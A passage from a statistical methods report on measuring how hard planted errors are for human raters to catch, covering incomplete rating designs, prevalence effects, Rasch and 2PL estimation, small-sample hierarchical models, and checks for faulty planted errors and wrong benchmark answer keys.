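Reviewing all sixty errors would take one rater fifty hours, so each rater can review only some of them. Statisticians call this an incomplete design. *Algorithms for optimizing model-based incomplete block designs* (Bjermo and Miller, 2026) gives the example of food tasting, where people tire before they have tried every product. If 40 tasters each try five of 20 products, there are about 4 × 10^167 ways to assign the products.

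Many of these designs would work, but the one chosen must be connected, meaning that a chain of shared errors links every rater to every other. In the small rotation below, the errors are split into four blocks and each rater reviews two blocks.

| Raters | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 11–20 | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 21–30 | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 31–40 | ✓ | | | ✓ |

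Raters 1–10 and 21–30 are given none of the same errors, but each group shares a block of errors with raters 11–20, which puts all three groups on the same scale. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* describes a ring of this kind with 99 raters and 198 pieces of music. Each rater judged four pieces, two of them shared with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first.

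The next design is broken.

| Raters | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 11–20 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 21–30 | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 31–40 | | | ✓ | ✓ |

Raters 1–20 and raters 21–40 have no errors in common, so abilities can't be compared between the two groups, even though each rater still reviews two blocks and each error still has 20 raters. Software may well report abilities for all 40 anyway, on the assumption that the two groups are equally able on average.

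This happens easily when people work in separate places. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied a British medical examination in which examiners marked candidates in pairs. If examiners A to D work together only at one centre, and E to H only at another, nobody can tell which centre is stricter. Once E examines with A at the first centre, all eight can be placed on one scale.

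A single link is enough in principle, but it is imprecise. Suppose the true ability gap between 20 specialists and 20 generalists is 1.5 logits, and both groups review one anchor error whose difficulty lies halfway between their abilities. Under the Rasch model, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.68 logits, nearly half the true gap. The standard error falls to 0.30 with five such anchors and to 0.21 with ten. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, mentions a rule of thumb of five shared raters and five shared tasks for linking two performance tests, but points out that the rule's author gave no basis for it. Large tests often share far more. The two forms of a college admission test in *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (2021) share 40 of their 120 questions.

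The company can avoid the problem by running the whole rotation once with specialists and once with generalists, which makes every error an anchor. Giving each rater a random subset of the errors also works if someone checks the connections before the raters start. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) treats the unseen questions in such a design as missing data under the Rasch model.

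### Matching errors to raters

Having weak raters review a hard error provides little information, because nearly all of them miss it. A team could instead give each error to the raters whose responses would be most informative, but choosing those raters requires some knowledge of the error's difficulty and the raters' abilities, which the pilot is supposed to provide.

Bjermo, Fackle Fornius and Miller (2024), in *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test*, compared random allocation with an optimal design by simulating about 39,000 examinees who each answered 10 of 40 new questions. When the true abilities and question properties were known, random allocation needed 15.5% more examinees to match the optimal design's precision. This advantage fell to about 10% when the abilities were estimated, and to about 5% when the question properties were also estimated,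 from a sample of 200 examinees. The optimal design often gave less precise results than random allocation for the easiest questions. In a pilot with 40 raters, a 5% gain is equivalent to adding two raters.

Sequential designs use earlier responses to choose later participants, and stop when the estimates are precise enough. In Chang's simulations, a two-stage version needed about 890 examinees on average to calibrate a question with a = 1 and b = 0, compared with about 1,540 under random selection. A more conventional optimal design needed about 1,880, more than random selection did. The stopping rule could also end sampling too early. For a very easy question with a true difficulty of −2, random selection stopped after about 660 examinees, with an average estimate of −0.9.

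Both studies simulated multiple-choice tests, where the model must also estimate the chance of a lucky guess, so the gains may differ for planted errors. A simple two-round version seems sensible for a small pilot. After about ten raters have reviewed each error, the team can send the errors that everyone caught to weaker raters and the errors that nobody caught to stronger ones. It shouldn't discard any of these errors yet, since even if the true catch rate for an error is 80%, all ten raters will catch it about one time in nine.

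The analysis must then include the responses that determined which raters were shown which errors, as *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) explains for adaptive tests. If only strong raters were shown an error in the second round and the model treats them as average, it will underestimate how hard the error is to find.

### How many clean controls to include

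Clean controls don't help estimate how difficult the planted errors are, but using only a few can make those errors look easier than they are. People miss more errors when they expect errors to be rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, and planted errors in a pilot are usually much more common than flaws in ordinary work.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports on people who labelled images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of them. The team then ran an experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback, and the rest did not. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images with feedback in one condition and 50% in the other, but 20% of the images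 without feedback in both. On the images without feedback, people in the 20% condition missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. In the 50% condition, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

The low prevalence effect can be large. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when targets made up half of the trials, a difference of about one logit. Forensic trainees did not differ reliably from novices.

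If prevalence only changes how strict raters are, the damage is limited, because the clean controls reveal the change. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) supports that assumption with 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their sensitivity. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

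The types of error in the pilot may matter too. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a rare T or O among similar letters, and sometimes added 50 extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, four-fifths of the extra targets were the same letter. In the ordinary trials, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the other letter's rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been due to chance. False alarms stayed below 2%. Eye tracking in a related experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more common extra target. If most of the errors in a pilot are wrong figures, raters may also learn to check figures first, which would make those errors look easier relative to omissions. The mix of planted errors should therefore resemble the mix of natural flaws,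 as far as anyone knows it.

Matching the natural frequency of errors as well is rarely practical. If 5% of real outputs are flawed, a rater who sees 20 planted errors would also have to review 380 clean outputs. A reasonable compromise is to make about half the outputs clean and have other raters review a few of the same errors at a more realistic frequency. The difference in catch rates then shows roughly how far off the pilot's difficulty estimates are.

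### Feedback, fatigue and repeated outputs

Telling raters after each answer whether they were right makes the prevalence effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold in studies that did this than in studies without feedback. Feedback also teaches raters what planted errors look like, so their ability may rise during the pilot, but the model assumes that ability is constant. Raters can instead get feedback only in a short practice round. Errors should be about as common in that round as in the pilot, because the effects of prevalence and feedback can persist, as *How one block of trials influences the next* reports for judgments of skin lesions.

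Fatigue distorts difficulty estimates when every rater works through the outputs in the same order. If tiredness lowers raters' ability by half a logit by the end of a session, an error that everyone sees last will look half a logit harder than it would have at the start. Giving each rater a different random order spreads this effect evenly over the errors. It doesn't remove it, so sessions should be about as long as the raters' normal shifts.

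The original version of an altered output makes a good clean control because it differs from the flawed version only in the error. But a rater who sees both can find the error by comparing them or by remembering what the original said. Epping and colleagues did not show anyone the same image twice within a contest, apart from rotated copies. In a pilot, half the raters can review the flawed version of an output while the other half review the original, and the two groups can swap roles for the next output.

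## Fitting difficulty, discrimination and rater ability

The pilot produces a table with a catch, a miss or a blank for each rater and planted error. To fit a model, an analyst looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the recorded catches and misses most probable. This is easy for one error and a few raters of known ability, but in a real pilot the abilities are also unknown, and some errors will probably have no misses or no catches.

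### The likelihood and the scale

Let y be 1 if a rater caught an error and 0 if they missed it. Under the 2PL the probability of a catch is P = σ(a(θ − b)), so the probability of the actual result is P for a catch and 1 − P for a miss. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole table gives the likelihood:

L = ∏ P^y × (1 − P)^(1 − y)

The product includes every review that took place and leaves out the blanks. Multiplying is valid only if the results are independent given the raters' abilities, meaning that catching one error doesn't make a rater more likely to catch the next than their ability implies.

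Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so the likelihood can't determine the scale's zero and the analyst has to choose it. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) sets the average item difficulty to zero. *A method for quantifying individual decision thresholds of latent print examiners* (Luby, 2023) instead sets the average examiner ability to zero, so an average examiner succeeds half the time on an item of difficulty 0.

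The 2PL also needs a unit. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction, so analysts usually fix the standard deviation of the abilities at 1. In the Rasch model, fixing every discrimination at 1 already sets the unit, so analysts estimate that standard deviation from the data. Requiring positive discriminations fixes the direction of the 2PL's scale, which is otherwise undetermined because reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination doesn't change the likelihood.

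### One error by hand

Suppose five raters with known abilities of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 review the same error, and two of them catch it. Under the Rasch model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the error's difficulty, b, is the expected number of catches minus the actual number, so the likelihood peaks where the two are equal. The table shows each rater's chance of catching the error at three possible difficulties.

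| Rater's ability | b = 0 | b = 0.45 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 19% | 12% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 28% | 18% |
| 0 | 50% | 39% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 51% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 63% | 50% |
| Expected catches | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The estimate is about 0.45, and the formula used to plan the pilot gives it a standard error of 0.96. With only five raters, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 2.3, so an average rater's true chance of catching this error could be anywhere from 9% to 81%.

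If two raters catch a planted error, the Rasch model gives it the same estimated difficulty whichever two they were. In the 2PL, the estimated discrimination depends on which two. If the two weakest raters caught the error and the others missed it, the best-fitting discrimination is negative, which implies that more skilled raters are less likely to catch it. If the two strongest caught it, the likelihood keeps rising as the curve gets steeper, so the discrimination has no finite estimate.

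### Errors that everyone catches

Difficulty estimates can become infinite in the same way. If all five raters catch an error, the expected number of catches would have to be exactly five, which is impossible at any finite difficulty. The chance that all five catch it is 23% at b = −1.24, 74% at b = −3 and 96% at b = −5, and it keeps rising towards 100% as b falls, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. If nobody catches the error, the estimate goes to plus infinity.

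A prior distribution solves this by representing how plausible each difficulty was before the pilot. The analyst multiplies the likelihood by the prior and takes the difficulty where the product is highest as the estimate. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate for the error that all five raters caught is −1.24.

That looks like a measurement, but much of it comes from the prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 2 moves the estimate to −2.25. The narrower prior assumes that about two-thirds of planted errors lie within one logit of zero and that fewer than one in 40 is easier than −2. A team that deliberately planted some blatant errors knows that this is false. (It could base the prior on how AI models did on the same errors, but that brings in assumptions of its own.)

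The prior also affects ordinary errors. For the error that two of the five raters caught, the narrower prior moves the estimate from 0.45 to 0.24. This pull towards the centre is called shrinkage, and it weakens as data accumulate. For normal distributions, the weight on an error's own data is τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the prior's standard deviation and s is the standard error of the estimate without a prior. With τ = 1, the weight is about 0.5 when s = 0.96 and about 0.9 when s = 0.32, the best case for 40 raters.

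### Four ways to handle unknown abilities

In the example the abilities were known. When they aren't, the main methods of estimation differ mostly in what they do about them.

Joint maximum likelihood estimates each person's ability along with the item values. As *On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) describes, the analyst can hold the item values fixed while finding the best ability for each person, then hold the abilities fixed while finding the best values for each item, and repeat. For the Rasch model, according to *An "Estimation Bias" Shootout in the Wild West*, the expected totals end up matching the actual totals in every row and column of the table of responses.

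The joint method exaggerates the differences between errors. Suppose a group of raters reviews just two errors, A and B, and 20 raters catch only A while 10 catch only B. The joint method places all 30 halfway between the two difficulties, because a rater there is expected to catch one error. If B is harder than A by d logits, a rater at the halfway point has a σ(d/2) chance of catching A. Since 20 of the 30 caught A, σ(d/2) must equal 2/3, so d/2 is ln 2, or 0.69, and d is 1.39.

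Conditional maximum likelihood avoids estimating the abilities by taking the number of errors each rater caught as given and modeling only which errors they were. Under the Rasch model, if a rater caught exactly one of the two errors, the probability that it was A is σ(d), whatever the rater's ability. This gives an estimate of 0.69 for d, half the joint estimate.

Recruiting more raters, however many, wouldn't help the joint method, since each one brings another unknown ability. This is called the incidental parameter problem, and *Redefining Item Response Models for Small Samples* (2025) gives it as a reason why item response models need special estimation methods. Having each rater review more errors does help. With n errors, the exaggeration is a factor of roughly n/(n − 1), or about 5% for 20 errors. *Estimation considerations*, from the documentation for Winsteps, which uses the joint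 method, argues that the bias is often smaller than the standard errors. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) also objects to the method's reputation for being statistically inconsistent.

The conditional method is attractive because it requires no assumption about how abilities are distributed, an argument Steinfeld and Robitzsch (2021) summarise in *Item parameter estimation in multistage designs*. But it doesn't work for the 2PL, because the unknown discriminations determine how much each catch counts. It also gets no information about the errors from a rater who caught all or none of them. In its ordinary form, it can give wrong estimates if a rater's early results decided which errors they saw later, as they might in a two-round pilot.

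Marginal maximum likelihood assumes that abilities come from some distribution, usually a normal one. For each rater, the software computes the probability of their results at every possible ability, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how common that ability is. The number of unknowns therefore doesn't grow with the number of raters, and the method can fit the 2PL. However, the assumed distribution may be wrong. The abilities of a mixed group of specialists and generalists could easily have two peaks, in which case each group should at least have its own mean.

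Hierarchical Bayesian fitting also assumes a distribution of abilities, and adds one for the difficulties and one for the discriminations. It estimates the centre and spread of these last two distributions from the pilot, whereas a fixed prior sets them in advance. If most of the planted errors turn out to be easy, the difficulty estimate for an error that everyone caught is pulled towards an easy average instead of towards zero.

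| Method | Treatment of abilities | Main drawback | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Estimates each one separately | Exaggerates differences when raters review few errors | Rasch model, many errors per rater |
| Conditional | Removes them by using each rater's number of catches | Can't fit the 2PL | Rasch model, abilities of unknown distribution |
| Marginal | Averages over an assumed distribution | Unstable for the 2PL in small samples | Several hundred raters per error |
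| Hierarchical Bayesian | Estimates them along with their distribution | Pulls unusual errors towards the average | Small pilots |

For the Rasch model, the choice of estimation method usually matters less than these faults suggest. In the simulations of *A Comparison of Estimation Methods for the Rasch Model* (2021), variants of the joint and conditional methods were competitive with the marginal one. The R package eRm implements the conditional method, and *Assessing Rasch measurement estimation methods across R packages with yes/no vocabulary test* applied the package to language-test data.

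### A model for a small pilot

König, Spoden and Frey (2020), in *An Optimized Bayesian Hierarchical Two-Parameter Logistic Model for Small-Sample Item Calibration*, designed a version of the hierarchical 2PL for small samples. Slightly simplified and written for planted errors, it is:

```
catch[i, j]  ~  Bernoulli( σ( a[j] × (θ[i] − b[j]) ) )

θ[i]         ~  Normal(0, 1)
log a[j]     ~  Normal(μa, τa)
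b[j]         ~  Normal(μb, τb)

μa           ~  Normal(0, 1)
μb           ~  Normal(0, 2)
τa, τb       ~  half-Cauchy(0, 1)
```

Here i is the rater, j is the error, and the second number in each normal distribution is its standard deviation. The line for θ fixes the zero and unit of the scale. Modelling the logarithm of a keeps the discriminations positive. The half-Cauchy is a distribution over positive numbers that gives more weight to small spreads but allows large ones, so the amount of shrinkage is estimated from the data. The original also allows difficulty and discrimination to be correlated. For a Rasch model, the analyst sets every a to 1 and estimates the standard deviation of θ.

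A program called Stan draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the data and the priors. The average of the draws for each unknown is its estimate, and their spread shows the uncertainty. König and colleagues published the complete model, about 50 lines of code, in an online supplement to their paper. The code draws standard normal values and rescales them into difficulties and discriminations. This approach is worth copying because drawing difficulties and discriminations directly from their own distribution often caused sampling problems with fewer than 500 respondents.

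### How few raters are enough

The usual advice is to have more than 500 respondents before fitting a 2PL, but hardly any team could recruit that many raters to look for planted errors. König and colleagues simulated tests of 25 or 50 questions with between 50 and 500 respondents. With their hierarchical model, the average bias in the estimates of difficulty and discrimination barely grew as the sample shrank from 500 to 100. A Bayesian version with fixed priors underestimated the discriminations at almost every sample size.

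König, Spoden and Frey tested the model much more widely in their later study, *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (2022), which simulated 864 conditions, varying how much the questions differed and which priors the model used. The hierarchical estimates now had little average bias even with 50 respondents. Marginal maximum likelihood did badly in samples that small, and between 75% and 89% of its solutions were unusable when the questions differed most from one another. The methods differed most in their estimates of discrimination and hardly at all in their estimates of ability.

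Individual estimates can be imprecise even when the average bias is small. Even if the analyst knew every rater's ability, 50 responses to an error of middling difficulty would leave a standard error of about 0.3 logits. When König and colleagues looked at questions with particular discriminations, they found largely unbiased estimates across the whole range of them only with at least 100 respondents. Their simulated respondents also had a single ability and followed the 2PL exactly, unlike real raters.

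When raters in a pilot see only some of the errors, the sample size to compare with these results is the number of raters per error. A pilot with 40 raters per error is smaller than the smallest sample in either study. The Rasch model is safer at that size, though also fitting the hierarchical 2PL may reveal an error with an unusually flat or steep curve. *Redefining Item Response Models for Small Samples* reports good results from another Bayesian form of the 2PL with 50 to 100 people and as few as 5 to 10 questions.

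König and colleagues applied the hierarchical model to 27 exam questions that 80 psychology students had answered. Marginal maximum likelihood could not estimate the difficulty of one question because every student got it right. The hierarchical model gave it a difficulty of −3.03, with a standard error of 0.72. The exam was easy, with an average difficulty of −2.13, and the model pulled the estimate towards that average. For another question, marginal maximum likelihood gave a difficulty of −98.75, with a standard error of about 2,170, while the hierarchical model gave −2.84.

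Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, had these problems with 45 students and 22 exam questions written by GPT-4o. They had to drop five questions because every student answered them identically, and they fitted a 2PL to the other 17 by marginal maximum likelihood. The difficulties ranged from −45.39 to 9.26, and ten of the 17 discriminations were negative.

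A difficulty from a 2PL should be interpreted together with the question's discrimination. The question with a difficulty of −45.39 had a discrimination of only 0.058, so an average student's log-odds of answering correctly were about 2.6 (0.058 × 45.39), which is a 93% chance. The difficulty is so extreme because it marks where the curve crosses 50%, and an almost flat curve can cross that point very far from the average ability. Wróblewska and colleagues interpret the 9.26 as a question that almost nobody got right, but its discrimination was −0.42, which gives an average student a 98% chance of answering correctly.

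The study describes its estimates as acceptable and reports an average discrimination of 0.75, but the 17 values it lists average about −0.13. The small sample may not be the only cause of the negative values. The model used a single trait to explain both whether students answered correctly and how many stars they gave each question for quality. That trait may have largely reflected how generous a student was with stars, which need not be related to answering correctly.

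### Practising on simulated data

Before analysing the real table, a team can check that its model recovers known values from simulated data. The team invents plausible rater abilities and error difficulties, simulates catches and misses using the real assignment of errors to raters, fits the model and compares the estimates with the invented values.

McGrane, in *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics*, gives an example in R with 400 people and 10 items. The correlation between true and estimated difficulty was 0.998, with a typical error of 0.11 logits. For ability, the correlation was 0.761 and the typical error was 0.83 logits. The ability estimates are less precise because each uses only 10 responses, while each difficulty estimate uses 400. A pilot may therefore estimate the difficulty of its planted errors well but provide little information about any one rater's ability.

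A single simulated table could give good results by chance, so the analyst should repeat the simulation with new random numbers. If an outcome occurs in half of the runs, the standard error of that share is 16 percentage points after 10 runs and about 2 after 500. McGrane also recommends reporting how many fits failed. A method that looks accurate only after the analyst discards the failed fits may well fail on the real pilot too.

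### Fingerprint examiners

Forensic science provides an example of fitting these models to real data from human experts. In a study for the FBI, 169 fingerprint examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, and the organisers knew which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out, call the comparison inconclusive, or reject a crime-scene print as too poor to use. The evidence is by analogy, since comparing two prints is a different task from finding a flaw in a summary or a program. But the data have the same form, because the truth is known and each person judges a different subset of items.

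Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, fitted the Rasch model to these data. They scored correct matches and exclusions as 1 and wrong ones as 0, and treated inconclusive answers as missing. Their model was hierarchical, with examiners' abilities drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero and comparisons' difficulties from another whose centre and spread they estimated. Luby and Kadane counted only 8,267 conclusive answers out of 17,121, or about 49 per examiner and 11 per pair of prints. The small number per pair helps explain why Luby considered the same data too sparse for the 2PL.

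Estimated proficiency varied substantially among examiners who were right 94% to 96% of the time, because some had seen harder comparisons than others. Suppose two examiners are both right 95% of the time, which puts each of them 2.9 logits above the difficulty of their comparisons. If one saw comparisons with a difficulty of −4 and the other saw comparisons with a difficulty of −3, their abilities are −1.1 and −0.1, one logit apart.

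Some of the variation was probably noise. An examiner with 49 conclusive answers and a score of 95% has made two or three mistakes, and their ability estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.65 logits even if the difficulties are known exactly. A one-logit gap between two such examiners could easily be due to chance. The model adjusts for some examiners being given easier comparisons, but its ability estimates are still imprecise when examiners make so few mistakes.

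How the analyst scores the 4,907 inconclusive answers matters more than any detail of the fitting method. Luby and Kadane calculated that examiners got 7.5% of same-finger pairs wrong if inconclusive answers count as correct, 14% if the analyst ignores them and 55% if they count as errors. In the Rasch model, treating inconclusive answers as missing produced the narrowest range of raw scores and the widest range of estimated proficiencies. Luby and colleagues found that harsher scoring generally raised the proficiency estimates, because more comparisons then had high difficulty estimates. The examiners were no better, so a team shouldn't compare ability estimates from analyses that scored these answers differently.

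Treating inconclusive answers as missing also assumes that they occur at random, which they don't: examiners failed to reach a conclusion on 63% of same-finger pairs and 29% of different-finger pairs, counting the prints they rejected as unusable. To find out whether such answers came mainly from the examiners or the prints, Luby and Kadane fitted a Rasch-type model to whether each answer was conclusive. Differences between examiners accounted for 7% of the combined variance on same-finger pairs and 20% on different-finger pairs, so the prints mattered far more. In a similar study of bullets, the examiners' share reached 87% in one large group judging bullets from different guns. A planted-error team can run the same analysis on its "unsure" answers to see whether they come mainly from the errors or the raters.

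Luby avoids scoring inconclusive answers as right or wrong by splitting each judgment into three steps: whether the print is usable, whether the comparison leads to a conclusion, and whether that conclusion is correct. Her model includes a separate Rasch model for each step, so each examiner has one value for how readily they reject prints, another for how readily they answer "inconclusive" and a third for accuracy. Examiners differed mostly in the first two. On different-finger pairs, the model's predictions of whether an examiner would rule out a match were wrong 4% of the time, compared with 15% for an earlier regression based on raw rates.

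A planted-error study with many "unsure" answers could separate willingness to answer from skill in the same way. But the amount of data limits how finely the steps can be split. The fingerprint examiners made only six false matches, too few for Luby to model separately from missed matches.

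## Checking whether the fitted numbers can be trusted

Fitting software estimates a difficulty for every planted error, even if the model describes the raters badly. Most checks use residuals, which are the differences between what each rater did and what the model predicted. If the model predicted an 80% chance that a rater would catch an error, the residual is 0.2 if the rater caught it and −0.8 if they missed it. A team should look for faulty planted errors first, because one that isn't really an error distorts the ability estimates that the other checks rely on.

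### Faulty plants

Suppose an experimenter changes "<" to "<=" in a loop, and the extra iteration has no effect. Novices flag the change, while experts see that it is harmless and don't flag it. Because the answer key lists the change as a bug, the novices get credit for a catch and the experts don't.

A planted error is suspect if stronger raters catch it less often than weaker ones. The simplest test is the item–rest correlation, which is the correlation across raters between catching this error and the number of other errors caught. If raters saw different errors, their ability estimated from the other errors can replace that number. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that no two items can be negatively related under the Rasch model, because higher ability raises the chance of success on both.

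A sound error can still fail this test by chance. Suppose there are 40 raters, whose abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, and twenty other errors of medium difficulty with a discrimination of 1. If the error being tested is like the others, its true item–rest correlation is about 0.37, and the estimate will be negative about 1% of the time. If its discrimination is 0.5 instead, the true correlation is about 0.21, and the estimate will be negative about 10% of the time.

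An analyst who fits only the hierarchical 2PL may overlook a faulty planted error, because that model forces every discrimination to be positive. The error will seem to have a very flat curve.

Rasch software reports fit statistics instead. The outfit mean square is the average, across raters, of the squared residual divided by the variance that the model expects, P(1 − P). It should be close to 1, but it rises if the curve is flat or falling and drops if the curve is unusually steep. One surprising answer can change it a lot. A miss by a rater three logits above the error's difficulty contributes about 20, enough to raise an average over 40 raters from 1 to about 1.5. The infit mean square gives such answers less weight because it divides the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the variances.

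### Wrong answer keys in AI benchmarks

The best evidence that response patterns expose faulty items comes from AI benchmarks, where the respondents are AI models and the fault is an incorrect answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They fitted each item's curve twice, once assuming that a model of unlimited ability would always agree with the key and once assuming that it never would. They then ranked the items by how much better the second curve fitted.

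The second curve fitted better for 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items the test did not flag. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the top 200 had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 made these judgments after reading other models' arguments, so the percentages may reflect mistakes that strong models share. Ranking items by the plain item–rest correlation worked almost as well, with 98% precision in the top 100 and 88% in the top 200.

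A human pilot probably won't reach this precision. When Land and Bikel reduced the panel while preserving its range of ability, precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with all the models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Their models ranged from very small to the most capable available. A company's raters are probably more alike in ability, and each rater sees only some of the errors.

Of the seven benchmarks, RM-Bench is the most relevant to planted errors. Its developers made the chat questions by injecting factual errors into copies of GPT-4o's answers, and people checked the results. The test still flagged 13% of the pairs in which both answers had the same style. In one flagged pair, the planted error was calling an Indonesian chicken curry a soup, but the altered answer had the more authentic recipe. In some others, the injection had failed and the two answers had the same content.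 Checking errors before the pilot is evidently not enough. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) likewise reports poorly discriminating items in a benchmark that experts had reviewed.

An error that nobody catches has no item–rest correlation, so someone has to check it by reading it. Land and Bikel did this for 27 items on which every general-purpose model disagreed with the key. They judged the key wrong for 22 and the choice a matter of taste for the other five.

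Some flagged errors will turn out to be sound. The test flagged six of the 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions that two other experts had to answer correctly. Weaker models had answered these six almost at random, while stronger ones had agreed on a tempting wrong answer. A planted error could show the same pattern if experts trust a plausible claim that novices happen to doubt. Experts inspected the questions that Truong and colleagues' methods flagged on nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in at most 84%. *BenchBench* (2026) compared AI models as writers of test questions. Two people found only five fatally flawed questions among 146, too few to show whether the models whose questions more often had negative discrimination also wrote more flawed ones.

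Someone who knows the subject and did not plant the error should therefore read the output, the answer key and the strong raters' reports. If the key misdescribes a real flaw, the team can correct the key and rescore the reports. If there is no flaw, the team should remove the planted error. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) also mentions changing the guidelines for ambiguous cases. If the team rewrites an error, however, it becomes a new error and needs new raters. The team should then estimate everyone's ability again without the faulty planted errors. Land and Bikel avoided much of this distortion by estimating abilities only from items with an item–rest correlation above 0.2, then fitting all the items with those abilities fixed.

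### Several errors in one output

Farrag and Litvak both planted about ten errors per document. Planting several errors in each output saves reviewing time, but a rater who stops reading halfway misses every error after that point. The model treats these misses as independent evidence of low ability, so it understates the uncertainty in the rater's estimated ability. The 2PL also tends to exaggerate the discrimination of such errors, because results on one predict results on the others. In an invented example, a rater reviews ten outputs with three errors each, and results within an output have a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for ability. The thirty results then contain about as much information as 30/(1 + 2 × 0.3), or 19, independent ones.

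The usual test is Yen's Q3, the correlation between two errors' residuals across raters. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) follows a common rule and flags pairs with a Q3 above 0.20 or below −0.20. One pair of questions had a Q3 of 0.51 because knowing the answer to the first helped students answer the second. Planted errors can be linked in the same way, since a rater who notices a wrong total will probably recheck the figures above it.

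The 0.20 rule works badly in a small pilot. If 40 raters review two unrelated errors, Q3 will fall outside ±0.20 about a fifth of the time. Sixty errors form 1,770 pairs, so the rule would produce hundreds of false flags. A more reliable check compares the average Q3 for pairs of errors in the same output with the average for all other pairs. Twenty outputs with three errors each provide 60 same-output pairs, and their average Q3 has a standard error of only about 0.02.

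The cleanest remedy is to plant one error per output. If the data already exist, the team can combine the errors in an output into one item, scored by how many the rater caught. The spectroscopy study did this with its dependent pairs, using a model for ordered scores. However, combining errors gives up their separate difficulties. A shared effect for each output keeps them:

logit P = a(θ − b + γ)

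Here γ (gamma) is how much better or worse than usual a rater did on that output, perhaps because they knew its subject or skimmed it. It has an average of zero, and the analyst estimates its standard deviation. A standard deviation near zero means the results are close to independent, while a value of 1 logit would be as large as the differences between raters in the example above. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) discusses this kind of model for reading tests, where answers about the same passage stay correlated after allowing for ability. A small pilot probably has enough data to estimate only one standard deviation, shared by all the outputs.

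The shared effect is a better model of a rater who skims than of one who stops partway, because it raises or lowers the chance of catching each error in the output. The team could record how far each rater read and treat the unread errors as blanks. That would remove much of the dependence, but it would reward raters for not finishing.

### More than one skill

Suppose a security reviewer has an ability of 1.5 for security errors and −0.5 for statistical ones, and a statistician has the reverse. Both review a database vulnerability and a wrong significance test, each with a difficulty of 0.5. The security reviewer has a 73% chance of catching the vulnerability and a 27% chance of catching the wrong test, and the statistician's chances are reversed. A model with one ability per person gives both people the same θ and predicts 50% in all four cases.

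The symptom is correlated residuals among errors on the same subject, even when the errors are in different outputs. In *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), for example, two questions about tensor products had a Q3 of 0.24 after adjustment for the average. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) reports that simulated grades that depended on two abilities produced more flagged pairs than grades that depended on one, under every model tested.

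A valid planted error can also look faulty when finding the errors takes more than one skill. Truong and colleagues show that with several skills, two valid items can be negatively related. This can't happen if the skills are positively correlated and each helps with every item that depends on it. But if a team recruits half its raters from security and half from statistics, raters with more of one skill will tend to have less of the other. The team should calculate item–rest correlations within each half before it discards any items.

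*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (Wang, Wu and Qiu, 2025) describes raters whose skill varied by subject. Four raters judged essays by 363 students on four topics, using five criteria such as grammar and structure. Wang and colleagues converted the scores to pass or fail and calculated each rater's "capability", which has a maximum of 1. Capability measures how sharply the rater's chance of passing an essay rises with the student's ability, and it is lower for raters who are very lenient or severe.

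| Rater | Family | School | Sport | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| BE | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| CO | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DA | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

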